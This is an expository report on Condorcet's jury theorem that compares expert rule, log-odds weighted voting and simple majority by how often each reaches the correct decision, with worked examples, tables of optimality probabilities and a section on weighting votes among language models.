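# Expert Rule, Weighted Voting and Simple Majority: Which Way of Combining Judgments Is Most Often Right

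## The three rules and the question they answer

A group often faces a question that has a right answer, but none of its members can look it up. A jury must decide whether the defendant committed the crime. A central bank's committee must judge whether inflation will overshoot its target if interest rates stay where they are. The members disagree, and some are better judges than others, but the group must reach one decision. It can follow its best judge, hold a vote in which better judges have more votes, or count every vote equally.

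Which of these rules is right most often is an old mathematical question. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, worked on it in a 1785 essay on the probability of majority decisions. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, ranks the essay among the most cited and least read works in voting theory. Its length, 495 pages including a 191-page introduction, partly explains why few people read it. According to Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, Condorcet wanted to prove that majority rule is not only a fair way of making political choices but also the way most likely to produce good ones. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have since continued this work, which bears on any decision to defer to a single very capable adviser, human or AI.

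This report compares the three rules by how often each produces the correct decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this an epistemic standard, as opposed to a procedural one, which concerns whether everybody had a fair say.

### The model

Most of the theory starts from a simple model, which *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II* (Berend and Sapir, 2002) sets out in full. A group of n members faces two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each option is equally likely beforehand to be correct, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Each member picks the correct option with some probability p, which is that member's competence. All the members want to find the correct option. Their errors are independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, knowing whether one member is right doesn't help predict whether another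 is.

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) defines "correct" through payoffs. An option is correct in a given state of the world if choosing it there brings a larger benefit than choosing the other one. For someone going on a Sunday walk, taking an umbrella is correct if it rains, and leaving it at home is correct if it stays dry. When a student chooses between two answers to an arithmetic problem, logic rather than the weather determines which is correct. The model requires only that there be some fact that does not depend on how the group decides.

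Describing a member by one number p also assumes that nobody abstains and that each member is equally good at recognising either answer. Nitzan and Paroush state both assumptions explicitly. A radiologist who catches 95% of tumours but also sees tumours in half of all healthy scans does not meet the second, because the chance of a correct reading depends on which answer is true.

A person's competence also depends on the kind of question. An excellent judge of inflation may do no better than chance when judging witnesses. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, address the objection that competence is too vague a notion to use. Part of their reply is that in many settings we can estimate a person's competence, p, from their share of correct answers, as with multiple-choice exams or predictions of whether the price of gold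 will rise tomorrow.

### The rules

Under the expert rule, the group adopts the choice of its most competent member. Under simple majority rule, every vote counts the same and the option with more votes wins (an odd number of members avoids ties). Under weighted majority rule, each member's vote has a fixed weight, and the option with the greater total weight wins.

One formula covers all three rules. Each vote counts as +1 for one option or −1 for the other and is multiplied by the voter's weight, and the sign of the total gives the decision. As Romaniega's *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes, the expert rule gives weight 0 to everyone except the best member, and simple majority gives everyone weight 1. Many other rules lie between these two. Berend and Sapir mention a committee of five with weights 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, where the top member's choice wins unless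 the next three all oppose it, and the fifth member's vote has no effect.

A three-member group has 256 possible rules for turning each pattern of votes into a decision, including strange ones such as doing the opposite of whatever everyone agrees on. Within the model, the most accurate rule is always a weighted majority, with weights that depend on the members' log-odds of being right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

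Condorcet's own result is for the simplest case, where all members have the same competence p. If p is above one half, a simple majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy rises as the group grows through odd sizes, approaching certainty as the group gets very large.

If three members are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. A particular pair is right and the third member wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and there are three such pairs, so exactly two members are right with probability 0.441. The majority is right in all of these cases, so its accuracy is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or 78.4%. Accuracy rises to 83.7% with five such members, 87.4% with seven and 92.2% with eleven.

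Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that turns on adding members two at a time. Two newcomers can change the result only if the old group split as evenly as an odd group can. If the wrong side led by one vote, the newcomers rescue the decision when both are right, which has probability p². If the right side led by one, they spoil it when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Weighing each case by how often it comes up, the net gain from going from n = 2m + 1 members to n + 2 is

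C(n, m) × p^(m+1) × (1 − p)^(m+1) × (2p − 1),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways of choosing m members out of n. Everything in this product is positive except possibly the last factor, which is positive exactly when p exceeds one half. For one member growing to three at p = 0.7, it comes to 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.084, the step from 0.7 to 0.784.

The last factor also shows that if p is below one half, each added pair of members makes a correct majority less likely. Three members who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and a very large electorate of such people is almost certain to be wrong.

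Young gives an example that shows why a group of equally competent people should count their votes equally. A hundred people, each right 60% of the time, vote 55 to 45 for option a over option b. If a is correct, 55 people were right and 45 wrong; if b is correct, the reverse is true. This vote is (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, times as likely if a is correct as if b is, because 45 votes on each side cancel and leave only the lead of ten. If the two options were equally likely to be correct before the vote, a is now correct with probability 0.983. When everyone is equally competent, the option with more votes is more likely to be correct, and Shteingart and colleagues prove that no other rule does better in that case.

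The theorem's claim that large groups are almost certain to be right has held up less well than the rest of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this claim untenable for real electorates, because voters share evidence and therefore make the same mistakes.

### Two groups of three

The members of real groups are rarely equally good judges. Suppose Ana is the best judge in a group of three. She is right 80% of the time in one version of the example and 90% in the other, while Ben and Cleo are each right 70% of the time in both. The majority is right whenever at least two of the three are.

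| Who is right | Ana at 0.8 | Ana at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.392 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441 |
| Ana and Ben only | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.189 |
| Ana and Cleo only | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189 |
| Ben and Cleo only | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098 | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 |
| **Majority right** | **0.826** | **0.868** |
| **Ana alone right** | **0.8** | **0.9** |

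With Ana at 0.8, the group should vote. With Ana at 0.9, it should do what Ana recommends and not bother voting.

The two rules give different decisions only when Ben and Cleo agree with each other against Ana, so the better rule is the one that is right more often in those cases. If Ana's competence is 0.8, the pair is right and Ana wrong 9.8% of the time, while Ana is right and the pair wrong 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 7.2% of the time. Voting is therefore right 2.6 percentage points more often. If Ana's competence is 0.9, the figures are 4.9% and 8.1%, and voting is right 3.2 percentage points less often. The two rules are equally accurate when her competence is about 0.845.

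Summaries of Condorcet's theorem sometimes leave out the condition that everyone is equally competent. *Are Two Better than One?*, by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, opens with the claim that a majority is more likely to be right than any one of its members, which is false of the group with Ana at 0.9. The next paragraph gives the correct condition for a group of three, which is that simple majority is better than the expert rule if the log-odds weights of every pair of members add up to more than the third member's.

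Whether the expert rule is better than a majority vote also depends on the competence of the other members. Shapley and Grofman compare two groups of three, each with a best member of competence 0.70. In the first group, the other two members have competences 0.55 and 0.60. A majority is right 67.3% of the time, so the expert rule, which is right 70% of the time, is better. In the second group, the 0.55 is raised to 0.65. A majority is then right 71.9% of the time, so voting is better.

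Weighted voting has the same limitation, because no fixed set of weights is best for both versions of Ana's group. If three people have weights that rule out ties, either one person outweighs the other two together and always decides, or any two outweigh the third and the result is the same as simple majority. Weighted majority rule can match the better of the other two rules every time, but only if whoever sets the weights knows roughly how good Ana is.

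### What the model leaves out

The easiest assumptions to drop are that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose eleven jurors, each right 70% of the time, regard convicting an innocent person as nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Then they should convict only when the odds of guilt exceed 9 to 1. If guilt and innocence were equally likely to begin with, a 6–5 vote to convict gives odds of only 7 to 3, while a 7–4 vote gives (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so this jury should require seven votes to convict. Nitzan and Paroush show that such asymmetries change the threshold for a decision but not the voters' relative weights.

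A more serious omission is that the model ignores conflicting values. *Which rule is better* (Nitzan, 2009) distinguishes reconciling people who want different things from pooling the judgments of people who want the same thing but may err. Both are called voting, but the model covers only the second. Young's examples are directors who all want the firm to be profitable but disagree about which candidate for chief executive will make it so, and central bankers who all want long-run growth but disagree about interest rates. If some directors would rather protect their own division than the firm, the vote count reflects that preference and not just the evidence about the candidates.

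Some questions have no correct answer. Questions of taste may be among them, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the problem in politics is more often a vague question than the lack of a correct answer. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and the same vote can be correct on one reading and mistaken on the other.

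With more than two options, majorities can form a cycle in which every option loses to another. Young adapts an example of Condorcet's in which sixty voters judge which of three policies will cut crime most per dollar. Hiring more police beats longer prison sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats more police by 35 to 25. Counting votes is not enough to rank the three, so Condorcet discarded the weakest majority, here the 33 to 27, which leaves longer sentences first, training second and police last. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of judging any given pair correctly, and all these judgments are independent, that ranking is the one most likely to be true.

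### Where the three positions part

Everyone in this debate accepts the arithmetic, but they disagree about which of the model's assumptions hold in real groups. Condorcet anticipated most of these disagreements. According to Urken, the introduction to Condorcet's essay takes up voters of unequal competence, members who influence one another's votes, and bad faith, among other complications.

The rules differ in how much they require people to know about members' competence. Simple majority requires only some confidence that members are better than chance on the whole. The expert rule requires identifying the best member, and weighted voting requires an estimate of every member's competence. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) criticizes equal votes for ignoring differences in the quality of people's information. This is a real disadvantage if those differences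 are visible, but they can be hard to see. In Ana's group, the right rule depends on whether Ana is right 80% or 90% of the time, which is a difference of two answers over twenty past questions.

Independence matters most to supporters of voting, because a majority is more accurate than its members only when their errors don't coincide. If Ben and Cleo read the same newspaper and always vote alike, they outvote Ana whenever she disagrees with them. The majority is then right 70% of the time, which is worse than Ana alone, even if she is right only 80% of the time.

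In the model, a competent member is one who picks the option that is correct for the group. But an expert can know the correct answer and recommend something else, for money or out of conviction, and under the expert rule no other vote can correct it. Ordinary voters can also have private aims. Under majority rule, the others can outvote one such voter, but not a majority who share the same private aim.

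## The case for weighting votes by competence

If a group's members share one aim and err independently, and the group knows how competent each member is, weighted majority rule is the best rule available. The expert rule and simple majority are special cases of it, so a group that uses the right weights never does worse than it would under either of them, and it often does better than under both.

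### Where the weights come from

In one version of Ana's group, Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cleo are each right 70% of the time. Ana votes for option a, and Ben and Cleo vote for option b. If a is correct, Ana was right and the other two were wrong, and these votes had a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If b is correct, they had a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The two options were equally likely to be correct before the vote, so the odds are now 81 to 49 in favour of a.

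The same calculation works for any group. If a is correct, the probability of the votes is the product of p for every member who chose a and 1 − p for every member who chose b. If b is correct, p and 1 − p change places. The ratio of the two probabilities is

(product of p/(1 − p) over those who chose a) ÷ (product of p/(1 − p) over those who chose b).

So each member contributes one factor, p/(1 − p), which is that member's odds of being right. Ana's factor is 9, and Ben and Cleo have 7/3 each. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and the logarithm of the ratio is

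(sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over those who chose a) − (sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over those who chose b).

Option a is more likely exactly when this difference is positive. This is a weighted vote in which a member of competence p has the log-odds weight ln(p/(1 − p)). The formula picks the better rule in both versions of the example. Ana's weight is 2.20, while Ben and Cleo have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so Ana prevails. If Ana is right only 80% of the time, her weight falls to 1.39 and the other two prevail.

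The weight is zero for a member who does no better than a coin flip, and it has no upper limit. Raising a member's accuracy from 90% to 99% adds more weight (2.40) than raising it from 50% to 90% (2.20).

No other rule can do better. The group sees who sided with whom, but not who was right. When Ana stands against Ben and Cleo, either Ana alone is right, which happens 8.1% of the time, or Ana alone is wrong, which happens 4.9% of the time. A rule can always choose the same one of these or sometimes choose each, and it is right most often if it always chooses the more likely one. The same reasoning applies to the other ways the group can line up. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) proves optimality by pairing each case with its mirror image in this way. In Ana's group the more likely cases add up to 0.441 + 0.189 + 0.189 + 0.081 = 0.9, and no rule can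 remove the remaining 10% error. This is an instance of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to tell two hypotheses apart. In machine learning the same formula is called naive Bayes.

Economists usually credit the theorem to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. One of their examples is a firm run by its heads of production, marketing and personnel, who share the same goal for the firm but may differ in their ability to judge how to reach it. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley had proved the theorem independently in 1979, and Shapley and Grofman published it in 1984. They learned only afterwards that the mathematics had already appeared in other fields, for instance in William Pierce's 1961 Stanford thesis on building reliable digital systems out of redundant parts.

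### A panel of five

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) traces Shapley's proof to an example of Grofman's, in which a panel has two strong members, each right 90% of the time, and three weak ones, each right 60% of the time. The expert rule is right 90% of the time and simple majority 87.7%. Weighted voting is right 92.7% of the time, with log-odds weights of 2.20 for each strong member and 0.41 for each weak one.

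Members who are right 60% of the time can improve on one who is right 90% of the time, because their votes decide the outcome only when the two strong members disagree. The three weak members have a combined weight of 1.22, against 4.39 for the two strong members, so they can never overrule the strong members when those two agree. The strong members disagree 18% of the time, and their votes then cancel. In those cases, following either strong member would be right half the time, while a majority of the three weak members is right 64.8% of the time. Letting the weak members decide these cases therefore raises overall accuracy by 0.18 × 0.148, or 2.7 percentage points.

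Simple majority still lets the weak members settle these disagreements, but it also lets them win when all three oppose both strong members. In that situation the strong pair is 24 times as likely to be right as the weak trio (5.18% of all cases against 0.22%), so letting the trio win lowers the panel's accuracy by almost exactly five percentage points.

Karotkin, Nitzan and Paroush (1988) report in *The essential ranking of decision rules in small panels of experts* that only seven distinct rules can ever be the most accurate for panels of up to five people. Applied to Grofman's panel, with the strong members listed first, the seven rules perform as follows.

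| Weights | How the panel decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | The first member decides alone | 90.0% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | The majority of the first three wins | 91.8% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | The first member wins unless the next three all disagree | 91.8% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | The first member wins unless all the others disagree | 91.4% |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | The first member wins with the support of the second, the third, or both of the last two | 92.2% |
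| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | The first two win if they agree; otherwise the majority of the other three wins | 92.7% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | The majority of all five wins | 87.7% |

Simple majority comes last on this panel, and every rule that gives a strong member some extra weight while still counting the other votes beats the expert rule. These intermediate rules differ by at most 1.3 points, so using some sensible weighting matters more here than finding the best one.

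### How exact the weights must be

The log-odds weights are not the only ones that produce the best decisions. What counts is which combinations of members can outvote which others, and many sets of weights agree on that. Shapley and Grofman list several for the panel of five, including (0.47, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), which looks like rule by two people, and (0.26, 0.26, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16), which looks almost egalitarian. Both lead to the same decision for every pattern of votes. So does (0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.15), even though it treats the two equally competent members very differently. (The paper prints the log-odds weights themselves as 0.954 and 0.176, because it uses base-10 logarithms. Changing the base rescales all the weights and affects no decision.)

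This gives the group some room for error in estimating competence. If one strong member is right 90% of the time and the weak members 60%, the best rule stays the same as long as the other strong member's competence is between 85.7% and 93.1%. Just outside that range, the group loses little accuracy, because the first decisions to go wrong are those in which the evidence for the two options was nearly balanced. Large mistakes can do more harm. For example, taking a 90% judge for a 99% judge more than doubles that judge's weight. The theorem assumes that competence is known and doesn't address how well anyone can estimate it in practice.

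Unlike its substitutes, a member's log-odds weight depends only on that member's own competence, so an organisation could in principle assign it once and use it on every committee the person joins. Ana's vote, for example, multiplies the odds by 9 no matter who else has voted. Grofman and Shapley both found this independence surprising. Grofman and colleagues compare it to a fact about Bayes's theorem, that the order in which evidence arrives doesn't change the final probability.

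A member's influence, unlike their weight, depends on who else is in the group. In Shapley and Grofman's groups of three, the best member has a weight of 0.85. The other two start with a combined weight of 0.61, so they can never outvote the best member. Once the weaker of them improves from 55% to 65% accuracy, their combined weight rises to 1.02 and they can. The committee can account for this change by updating one person's weight, without redesigning its rules.

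### Unreliable members and lopsided questions

Someone who is right less than half the time has a negative log-odds weight. A member of competence 0.3 has a weight of −0.85, the negative of the weight for a member of competence 0.7, and the group should count that member's vote for a as a vote for b. Grofman and colleagues give the example of a group of three with competences 0.8, 0.8 and 0. If all three agree, they are certainly wrong, because the third member always is. Simple majority is right 64% of the time in this group, whereas doing the opposite of what the third member recommends is always right.

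Few groups would risk this in practice. People who are reliably wrong about a whole class of questions are presumably rare, and a poor record over a few questions may be bad luck. Leaving out a member with a poor record is more cautious, and it loses little accuracy if the member's true competence is close to one half.

Nitzan and Paroush's 1984 theorem shows how far the decision threshold shifts when one option is more likely to be correct beforehand or one mistake is worse than the other. It adds two terms to the weighted sum of votes. The first is the logarithm of the prior odds, ln(α/(1 − α)), where α is the probability, before anyone votes, that option a is correct. The second is the logarithm of the ratio of the stakes, which is the group's gain from choosing correctly when a is correct divided by its gain from choosing correctly when b is correct. The two terms have the same effect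 as two extra voters, each of whom always votes for the same option.

These extra voters can outweigh everyone else. The weights of the panel of five add up to 5.61, which is the logarithm of 273. If the panel's chair has good reason to think that a is 300 times as likely as b, the chair should choose a even if all five members vote for b, so there is no point in asking them.

The same reasoning applies to special majorities, such as the two-thirds vote that many bodies require for changing their constitutions. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derive the best threshold from the members' ability, their number and the strength of the initial presumption in favour of the status quo. For nine members who are each right 60% of the time, requiring six votes for a change is the best rule if prior odds and stakes together favour the status quo by between 1.5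 and 3.4 to 1. For 99 such members, requiring 66 votes is best only if the odds and stakes favour it by roughly 290,000 to 650,000 to 1, because a lead of 33 independent votes is overwhelming evidence. Hardly any presumption is that strong, so a large assembly that requires two-thirds needs some other justification, such as doubt that its members judge independently.

Some judges are better at recognising one answer than the other. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) also gives the best rule for this case, which assigns different weights to a judge's yes and no. For the radiologist who catches 95% of tumours but also sees them in half of all healthy scans, "tumour" has a weight of ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64, and "no tumour" has a weight of ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30. "No tumour" has the larger weight because this radiologist rarely misses a tumour, despite the many false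 alarms.

Psychologists have found that people distort probabilities, for instance by treating small ones as larger than they are. *The robustness of the optimal weighted majority rule to probability distortion* (2009) finds that distortion of the kind Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1992 changes neither the best rule nor its weights.

### How often the weighted vote is wrong

Being the best rule is no guarantee of being a good one, since a group of poor judges may have no good rule. Berend and Kontorovich measure what a group can achieve with a single number, the committee potential:

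Φ = sum over all members of (p − ½) × ln(p/(1 − p)).

The weighted vote is right when the members who are right hold more than half of the total weight, and Φ is the amount by which they exceed half on average. In the panel of five, half of the total weight is 2.81 and the members who are right hold 4.68 on average, so Φ is about 1.88. The vote can go wrong only if the weight held by the members who are right falls at least that far below its average.

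When the group knows its members' competences, the probability of a wrong decision lies between two limits:

3 / (4 × (1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ))) ≤ probability of error ≤ e^(−Φ/2).

The upper limit shows that a large potential guarantees a small error. A large potential is also the only way to get a small error, because the lower limit means that a group with a small potential must make mistakes fairly often whatever rule it uses.

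A member who is right 90% of the time contributes 0.88 to Φ, and one who is right 60% of the time contributes 0.041, so one of the former is worth about 22 of the latter. To lower the upper limit on its chance of error to 1%, a group needs a Φ of 9.2, which takes 11 members at 90% or 228 at 60%. For members only slightly better than chance, the contribution is approximately 4(p − ½)², so if everyone's edge over chance is halved, the group needs about four times as many members to reach the same Φ.

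Adding members therefore does not always bring a group's probability of error close to zero. Suppose the i-th member of a committee is right with probability 50% plus 40%/i, so that the first is right 90% of the time, the second 70% and the third about 63%. Every member is better than chance, but the potential never gets much above 1.3, so by the lower limit the probability of error stays above some fixed positive level however many people join. Condorcet's result that large groups are nearly certain to be right holds only if the competence of new members does not fall towards one half too quickly.

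The two limits are nearly useless as estimates for a small group. For the panel of five, they put the error between 0.007% and 39%, while the actual error is 7.3%. Kontorovich and Avital give tighter limits. Their upper limit, which comes from earlier work, is half the product of 2√(p(1 − p)) over all members. Their lower limit is the upper limit multiplied by e^(−s/2), where s is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the panel of five, these limits are 3.4% and 16.9%.

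### More than two options, and votes among language models

The theorem has a new use in combining several language models' answers to the same question. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the log-odds weights for questions with two possible answers, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends them to questions with K options.

The extension changes one step of the derivation. With two options, a member who errs can only choose the one other option. With K options, the errors spread over K − 1 wrong ones, and if they spread evenly, each particular wrong option gets a vote with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). A vote for an option therefore multiplies its odds against any rival by (K − 1)p/(1 − p), and the weight becomes

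ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(K − 1).

The option with the greatest total weight wins. For K = 2, the extra term is zero, so the weight is the same as before. A member who picks at random is right with probability 1/K and again has weight zero. A member who is right 40% of the time on a four-option question has a positive weight (0.69), although 40% accuracy on a yes-or-no question would be worse than a coin flip.

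Each additional option raises every member's weight by the same amount, so the weights become more equal in proportion. With two options, a member who is right 90% of the time has 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. With ten options the ratio is only 1.7, and simple majority comes close to the best rule. Ai and colleagues simulated four independent members, who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, answering 10,000 questions. With two options, simple majority was right 85.1% of the time, the best member 90.3% and the weighted vote 91.4%. With ten options, the figures were 95.5%, 90.1% and 96.8%. When there are many wrong answers, wrong votes scatter, so even a small group of members who agree is probably right.

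Ai and colleagues then tried the method on four language models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Phi-4, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In one task, the models predicted which of two answers the UltraFeedback dataset marks as better. In another, they answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice collection. In the third, they predicted which pregnant women and new mothers would drop out of a programme of health-information calls run by the nonprofit ARMMAN. The researchers set the weights using estimates of each model's accuracy, based on how the models' answers agreed with one another rather than on an answer key.

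| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote beat simple majority on all three tasks, though by no more than 1.5 points. Ai and colleagues also tested every group that could be formed by choosing either a stronger or a weaker model from each of the four developers. The weighted vote won 47 of these 48 comparisons, and the largest gains, up to 14 points, came in groups with weaker models. This is good evidence that weighting improves on equal votes when members differ a lot in competence, even when the weights are estimated.

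Weighted voting has a less impressive record against the best single model, which beat it on MMLU. Ai and colleagues reply that nobody could have identified that model without an answer key, which is fair for unlabelled data. But a group with good records of each member's past accuracy could simply have followed the best model.

If the weights had been correct and the errors independent, the weighted vote could not have done worse than one of its own members, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. A test with all eight models supports this conclusion. In theory, correct weights prevent an extra member from lowering accuracy, yet the eight models together did worse on every task than the four stronger ones alone (88.6% on MMLU, for example).

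Shared errors are probably a large part of the explanation. Ai and colleagues randomly shuffle the answer options, which spreads wrong votes evenly over positions A to D, but two models can still choose the same plausible wrong answer. On the 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, simple majority was right 17.2% of the time. The weighted vote did better but was still right only 24.8% of the time.

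Weighted voting can handle shared errors that arise because some questions are harder for everyone. Ai and colleagues model this by giving each member an ability β and each question an easiness α, so that a member's correct weight on a question is α × β. Since α is the same for every member, it scales both sides of the vote equally and cannot change the winner. The group can therefore use the abilities as weights without knowing how hard a question is. This works only if members' errors are independent once the difficulty is fixed, so it does not handle a misconception that several members share.

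## The case for following the most competent member

In some groups, one member's log-odds weight is greater than everyone else's combined. A weighted vote then always comes out the way that member votes, so the group can ignore the rest without any loss of accuracy. Nitzan and Paroush state the condition as a corollary of their 1984 theorem. In the basic model, the expert rule is the best of all rules if and only if

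ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) > sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over all the other members,

where p₁ is the competence of the best member. Without logarithms, the best member's odds of being right must exceed the product of everyone else's odds.

### One against all

The condition concerns only votes in which everyone else disagrees with the expert, because an expert who should prevail then should also prevail when someone agrees. Take an expert who is right 90% of the time (odds of 9) and colleagues who are each right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5). If five colleagues all disagree with the expert, their combined odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the expert is still more likely to be right. Six have combined odds of about 11.4, so the group should side with them.

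In a group of two, the better member always outweighs the other. To find how often the group is right, *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) adds the probability that both members are right, p₁p₂, to the probability that only the better one is, p₁(1 − p₂). The sum is p₁, the better member's own probability of being right. A second opinion from a less reliable adviser can make the group more or less confident, but it shouldn't change the decision.

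A presumption in favour of one option makes the condition harder to meet. An expert whose odds of being right are 9 to 1 only narrowly outweighs five colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because their combined odds are about 7.6 to 1. If prior odds and stakes together favour one option by more than about 1.19 to 1, that presumption and the five colleagues can together outweigh the expert, and the expert rule is no longer optimal.

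However, the expert rule may be almost as accurate as the best rule even when the condition fails. In the group with six colleagues, the best rule is to follow the expert unless all six disagree, which happens in only 0.84% of votes. This comprises 0.47% in which the colleagues are right and 0.37% in which the expert is right, so overruling the expert in these cases raises accuracy from 90.0% to 90.1%. A simple majority of the seven is right only 79.3% of the time.

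A simple majority needs about forty people who are each right 60% of the time to match this expert. It is right 89.8% of the time with 39 people and 90.3% with 41. Even a large crowd may not be enough if its members are barely better than chance. A majority of 1,001 people who are each right 51% of the time is right about 74% of the time, so a single adviser who is right 75% of the time is more accurate. More generally, Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021) prove in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* that a single top expert can be more accurate than a vote of the whole population if the population's average competence is only slightly above one half, and they work out how small that margin must be.

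### Knowing the ranking but not the numbers

A group may know less about its members than log-odds weights require. The partners of a firm may agree on who is the best judge of an investment, who is second best and so on, without knowing whether the best is right 80% or 90% of the time. They can still use any rule that depends only on rank, including the expert rule.

Researchers have compared such rules by drawing each member's competence independently from some distribution, computing the log-odds weights and identifying which rule those weights are equivalent to. A rule's probability of being optimal is the share of draws that lead to it.

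In the 1980s, Nitzan and Paroush used simulation to estimate how often each rule is optimal when competences are spread evenly between one half and 1. *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability* (Berend and Sapir, 2006) reproduces their results. In a group of three, the expert rule is optimal in 67.5% of draws and simple majority in 32.5%. In a group of four, the expert rule is optimal in 37.3% of draws, weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 in 35.0%, and a majority of the top three in 27.7%.

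Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, assumed instead that members' log-odds follow an exponential distribution, in which small weights are common and large ones rare. The expert rule is then optimal with probability n/2^(n−1). Any given member's weight exceeds a second member's with probability one half. If it does, the excess follows the same exponential distribution as the original weight, because that distribution is memoryless. The excess therefore exceeds a third member's weight with probability one half again. Repeating this for all n − 1 colleagues gives a probability of 1/2^(n−1) that the member outweighs them combined. Any of the n members could be the one who does, so this probability is multiplied by n.

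For groups of five, the two assumptions give these probabilities of being optimal:

| Weights, best member first | Evenly spread competences | Exponential log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 (expert rule) | 19.9% | 31.2% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 17.5% | 15.7% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (simple majority) | 2.2% | 1.0% |

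The expert rule ranks first under one assumption and second under the other, where weighted voting with weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 ranks first. Simple majority ranks last under both.

Berend and Harmse (1993), in *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information*, found that when competences are evenly spread, the expert rule is far more likely to be optimal than simple majority, especially on large panels. For n members, the expert rule's probability of being optimal is roughly 2n × 0.386^(n−1), while simple majority's is at most n/(3^s × (s!)²), where n = 2s + 1. For nine members, these formulas give about 0.9% and at most 0.02%.

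Both numbers are tiny because there are so many other rules. A group of five has seven weighted majority rules to choose from, a group of seven has 135, and a group of nine has 172,958.

### Optimal is not the same as accurate

*Algorithmic calculation of the optimality probability of decision rules* describes the probability that a rule is optimal as one of the commonly used measures of its efficiency, but this probability does not measure how often the rule is right. Berend and Sapir (2001), in *Optimality of the Expert Rule Under Partial Information*, call it a measure of the worst case rather than the average case, and they repeat this in later papers. To count as optimal, a rule must give the best answer for every pattern of votes, however rare. On a committee of eleven, simple majority fails this test if the six least competent members are less likely to be right than the five most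 competent when the two groups vote against each other. The expert rule fails if the expert is less likely to be right than all the other members when they vote together against the expert. Berend and Sapir say that comparing these probabilities does not show which rule is better.

The decisive voting patterns are rare in a typical group of five. If competences are spread evenly between one half and 1, the members' competences average 0.917, 0.833, 0.750, 0.667 and 0.583, from best to worst. In a group with these values, the expert stands alone in 2.6% of votes, and the other four are then nearly four times as likely to be right as the expert. The two best members oppose the other three in 3.1% of votes, and are then more than six times as likely to be right. Neither the expert rule nor simple majority is optimal for this group, but both give the right decision most of the time.

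*Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* (Gradstein and Nitzan, 1986) treats a rule's chance of being optimal and its expected accuracy as separate criteria. The expected accuracy of both rules is easy to derive when competences are evenly spread.

The expert rule is right as often as the best member is. On average, n random points divide an interval into n + 1 equal gaps, and the highest point lies one gap below the top. Here the interval has length one half, so the best member's expected competence is

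1 − 1/(2(n + 1)).

With five members, this is 1 − 1/12, or 0.917. With nine, it is 1 − 1/20, or 0.950.

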